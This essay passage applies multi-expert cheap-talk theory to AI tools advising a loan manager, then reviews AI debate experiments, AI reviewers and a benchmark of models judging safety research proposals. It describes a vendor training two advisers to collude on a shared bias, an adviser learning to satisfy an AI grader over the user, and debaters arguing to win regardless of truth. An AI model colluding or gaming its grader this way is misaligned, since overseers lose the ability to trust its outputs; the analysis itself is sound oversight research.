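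*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two advisers who speak in turn, with the second hearing what the first said. It proves that the decision maker can't always learn the true state. If both advisers lean the same way, she gains nothing by adding the more biased one. For example, a second tool that also favours large loans has no reason to correct a figure that the first has inflated.

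An adviser with the opposite bias does have a reason to dispute the first adviser's figure. Suppose the second tool favours loans that are $100,000 too small. After the first tool names a figure, the second can accept it or name an amount at least $200,000 lower. If it names a lower amount, the manager lends that amount.

For a company that deserves $500,000, the second tool's target is $400,000. If the first tool reports $500,000, either accepting that figure or cutting it to $300,000 would miss the target by $100,000, so the second tool may as well accept. If the first tool reports $600,000, the second disputes it and names $400,000. The first tool favors larger loans, but exaggerating leads to a smaller loan than reporting the truth would.

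The rule fails for companies that deserve less than $200,000, because a big enough cut would take the loan below zero. For those companies, the first tool reports only "under $200,000" and the manager lends $100,000. Her overall loss is 0.0007, which corresponds to a typical error of $26,000, compared with $176,000 when she listens to the first tool alone.

This depends on how she would respond to a dispute, although none occurs if both tools follow the rule. She has to lend the amount the second tool recommends, even though she knows it is biased low. If she raised the amount to correct for that bias, the prospect of a dispute would deter the first tool less.

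She also has to know which way each tool is biased. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studies two partly informed experts who alone know whether they are moderately or extremely biased. A decision maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better consulting one expert than two.

### Decisions with more than one part

A bank usually decides other terms of a loan besides its size, such as its length. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two advisers can reveal far more when a decision has several dimensions. The method is to rely on each adviser only for questions where its bias doesn't matter. Suppose one tool is biased towards larger loans but unbiased about their length, and another is biased towards longer loans but unbiased about their size. The manager can then ask the first about length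 and the second about size.

The method also works when the biases overlap. For example, with size and length each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, tool A is biased toward loans that are 0.1 too large, and tool B toward loans that are 0.1 too large and 0.1 too long. The manager asks B for the right size and A for the sum of the right size and length, then subtracts to get the length.

Suppose a company deserves a loan of size 0.5 and length 0.4. If both tools report truthfully, B reports the size, 0.5, A reports the sum, 0.9, and the manager gets both parts right. If B reports 0.6 instead, she makes the loan larger but cuts the length to 0.3. Measured from B's preferred loan, the squared errors add up to 0.04, compared with 0.02 if B had reported truthfully. If A inflates the sum, only the length changes, and A's preferred length is already the same as hers.

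Unlike the rule of lending the smaller amount, this method still works with small errors, because every pair of reports describes a possible loan and the manager never has to decide which tool lied. The biases can be large, and the tools don't need to know each other's aims in full. But the method fails if their biases lie along the same line, which happens when both want larger and longer loans in the same proportion or when one wants exactly the opposite of the other.

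Battaglini also proves that, with squared losses, at least one tool would gain by changing its report from any other pair of reports. Both tools could still gain from a binding deal. If both raised their figures by 0.1, the loan would be 0.1 too large but the right length, and both prefer that to the honest outcome. B would normally break such a deal by raising its figure less, but a vendor that sold both tools could train them to keep the deal.

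The manager doesn't have to know the biases exactly. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, consider a receiver who is unsure of the size and direction of the biases and can't choose every policy. They prove that if any equilibrium reveals everything, there is also one in which small deviations bring only small punishments.

### Debate between AI systems

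In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, which uses AI systems as opposing advisers. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks a winner.

Debate can't entirely replace verification. A debater, like the prosecutors trained on Old Bailey cases, wants its side to win whatever the facts are, so a judge who couldn't check any of the claims would learn nothing from who won. Debate works only if something makes the truth easier to defend, such as a quotation the judge can look up or an example that exposes a mistake.

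Early experiments created this advantage by letting the debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that these judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate's benefit shrank when judges could see everything the debaters could. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the comparison also put the single model at a disadvantage, because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

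Two more recent studies tested people as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debate sessions with sessions in which people heard from one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In its debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

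| Study and arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| The same study, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The same study, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| The same study, debate with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is still not much better than guessing. Carro and colleagues' debate judges also started with lower accuracy than those with one adviser, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues then tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

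AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When copies of one model deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, which suggests that the judges' independence matters more than their number.

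Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The adviser defended its own answer instead of an assigned one, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem. The gains below are in points on a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Adviser and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
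|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where the critic helped, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A bank might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique of each memo.

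In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves once they had a critic's response, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge tests its claims. With five pairings, this rule is plausible but not established. It also comes from tasks where a program can confirm the right answer.

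A very weak judge may find an argument between experts too hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having advisers settle their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for two stronger ones. A shared conclusion is easier to check than an argument, but advisers with the same bias or blind spot would agree too easily.

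### Who controls an AI reviewer

A bank could have a second AI review every memo and let the manager sign whatever it passes. Such a reviewer can be far better than a person at stopping errors, as Anthropic's classifier was when it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the permission test. But if the manager can't tell when the reviewer is wrong, she has no more control over it than she had over the first AI.

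In the earlier example, the tool recommends every application with a quality above 0.5, but the manager would approve only those above 0.6. If she approves a recommended application only when a reviewer with a threshold of 0.55 agrees, the bank makes every loan above 0.55. Her average gain rises from 0.075 to 0.079 per application, close to the 0.08 she would get if she could see the quality herself. But the reviewer's threshold now decides which loans are made. If she later wanted a threshold of 0.7, the bank would still make every loan above 0.55 unless she could change the reviewer. If she can set the reviewer's threshold and confirm that the reviewer applies it, she gets exactly the loans she wants without reading any applications. Otherwise, real authority has passed to whoever built the reviewer. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.45 would add nothing, because it would approve everything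 the tool recommends.

AI developers already face this problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. The adviser may also learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, but it matches what the theory predicts for a system trained against an AI judge.

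Reviewers are weakest where no test can settle the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was confident about after discussion. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

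The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were newer than Fable 5 and among the best models at other tasks. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

The benchmark measures agreement with experienced researchers, not whether a proposal would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than theirs could in principle score badly. But better judgement wouldn't explain the faults that Baig and colleagues found. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both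 proposals answered the same question. If a laboratory let such a reviewer choose its projects, the choice would depend partly on the order in which the proposals were listed.

### What the manager still has to verify

A good critic can leave the manager with one decisive claim to check. Suppose the critic reports that the company's largest customer left in March and cites a letter in the file. The manager can read the letter in five minutes, which costs about $6 at the analyst's rate of $3,000 for a 40-hour week, so checking every such claim would be worthwhile even for a tool with a bias of only $6,000. She gets some control back because she can rely on the letter without trusting either system. An objection that is only "the loan looks too large" gives her nothing to check.

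It is harder to interpret the result when the critic raises no objection. This is reassuring only if the critic usually finds a problem when there is one. The bank can measure how often it does by planting errors, as it would to test a human reviewer.

The bank can also use planted errors to test whether two reviewers are independent. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four errors should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second reviewer catches only five of the 20 that the first missed. Buying the reviewers from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, since both may have learned from similar data. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever a vendor updated its product.

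The bank can use a memo to test a reviewer only if experts agree that the memo is wrong. They will agree about a wrong date or a missing lawsuit, but they may not agree on matters of judgement. In TASTE, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 per cent of the time before discussion, and even confident judgements after discussion matched only 68 per cent of the time.
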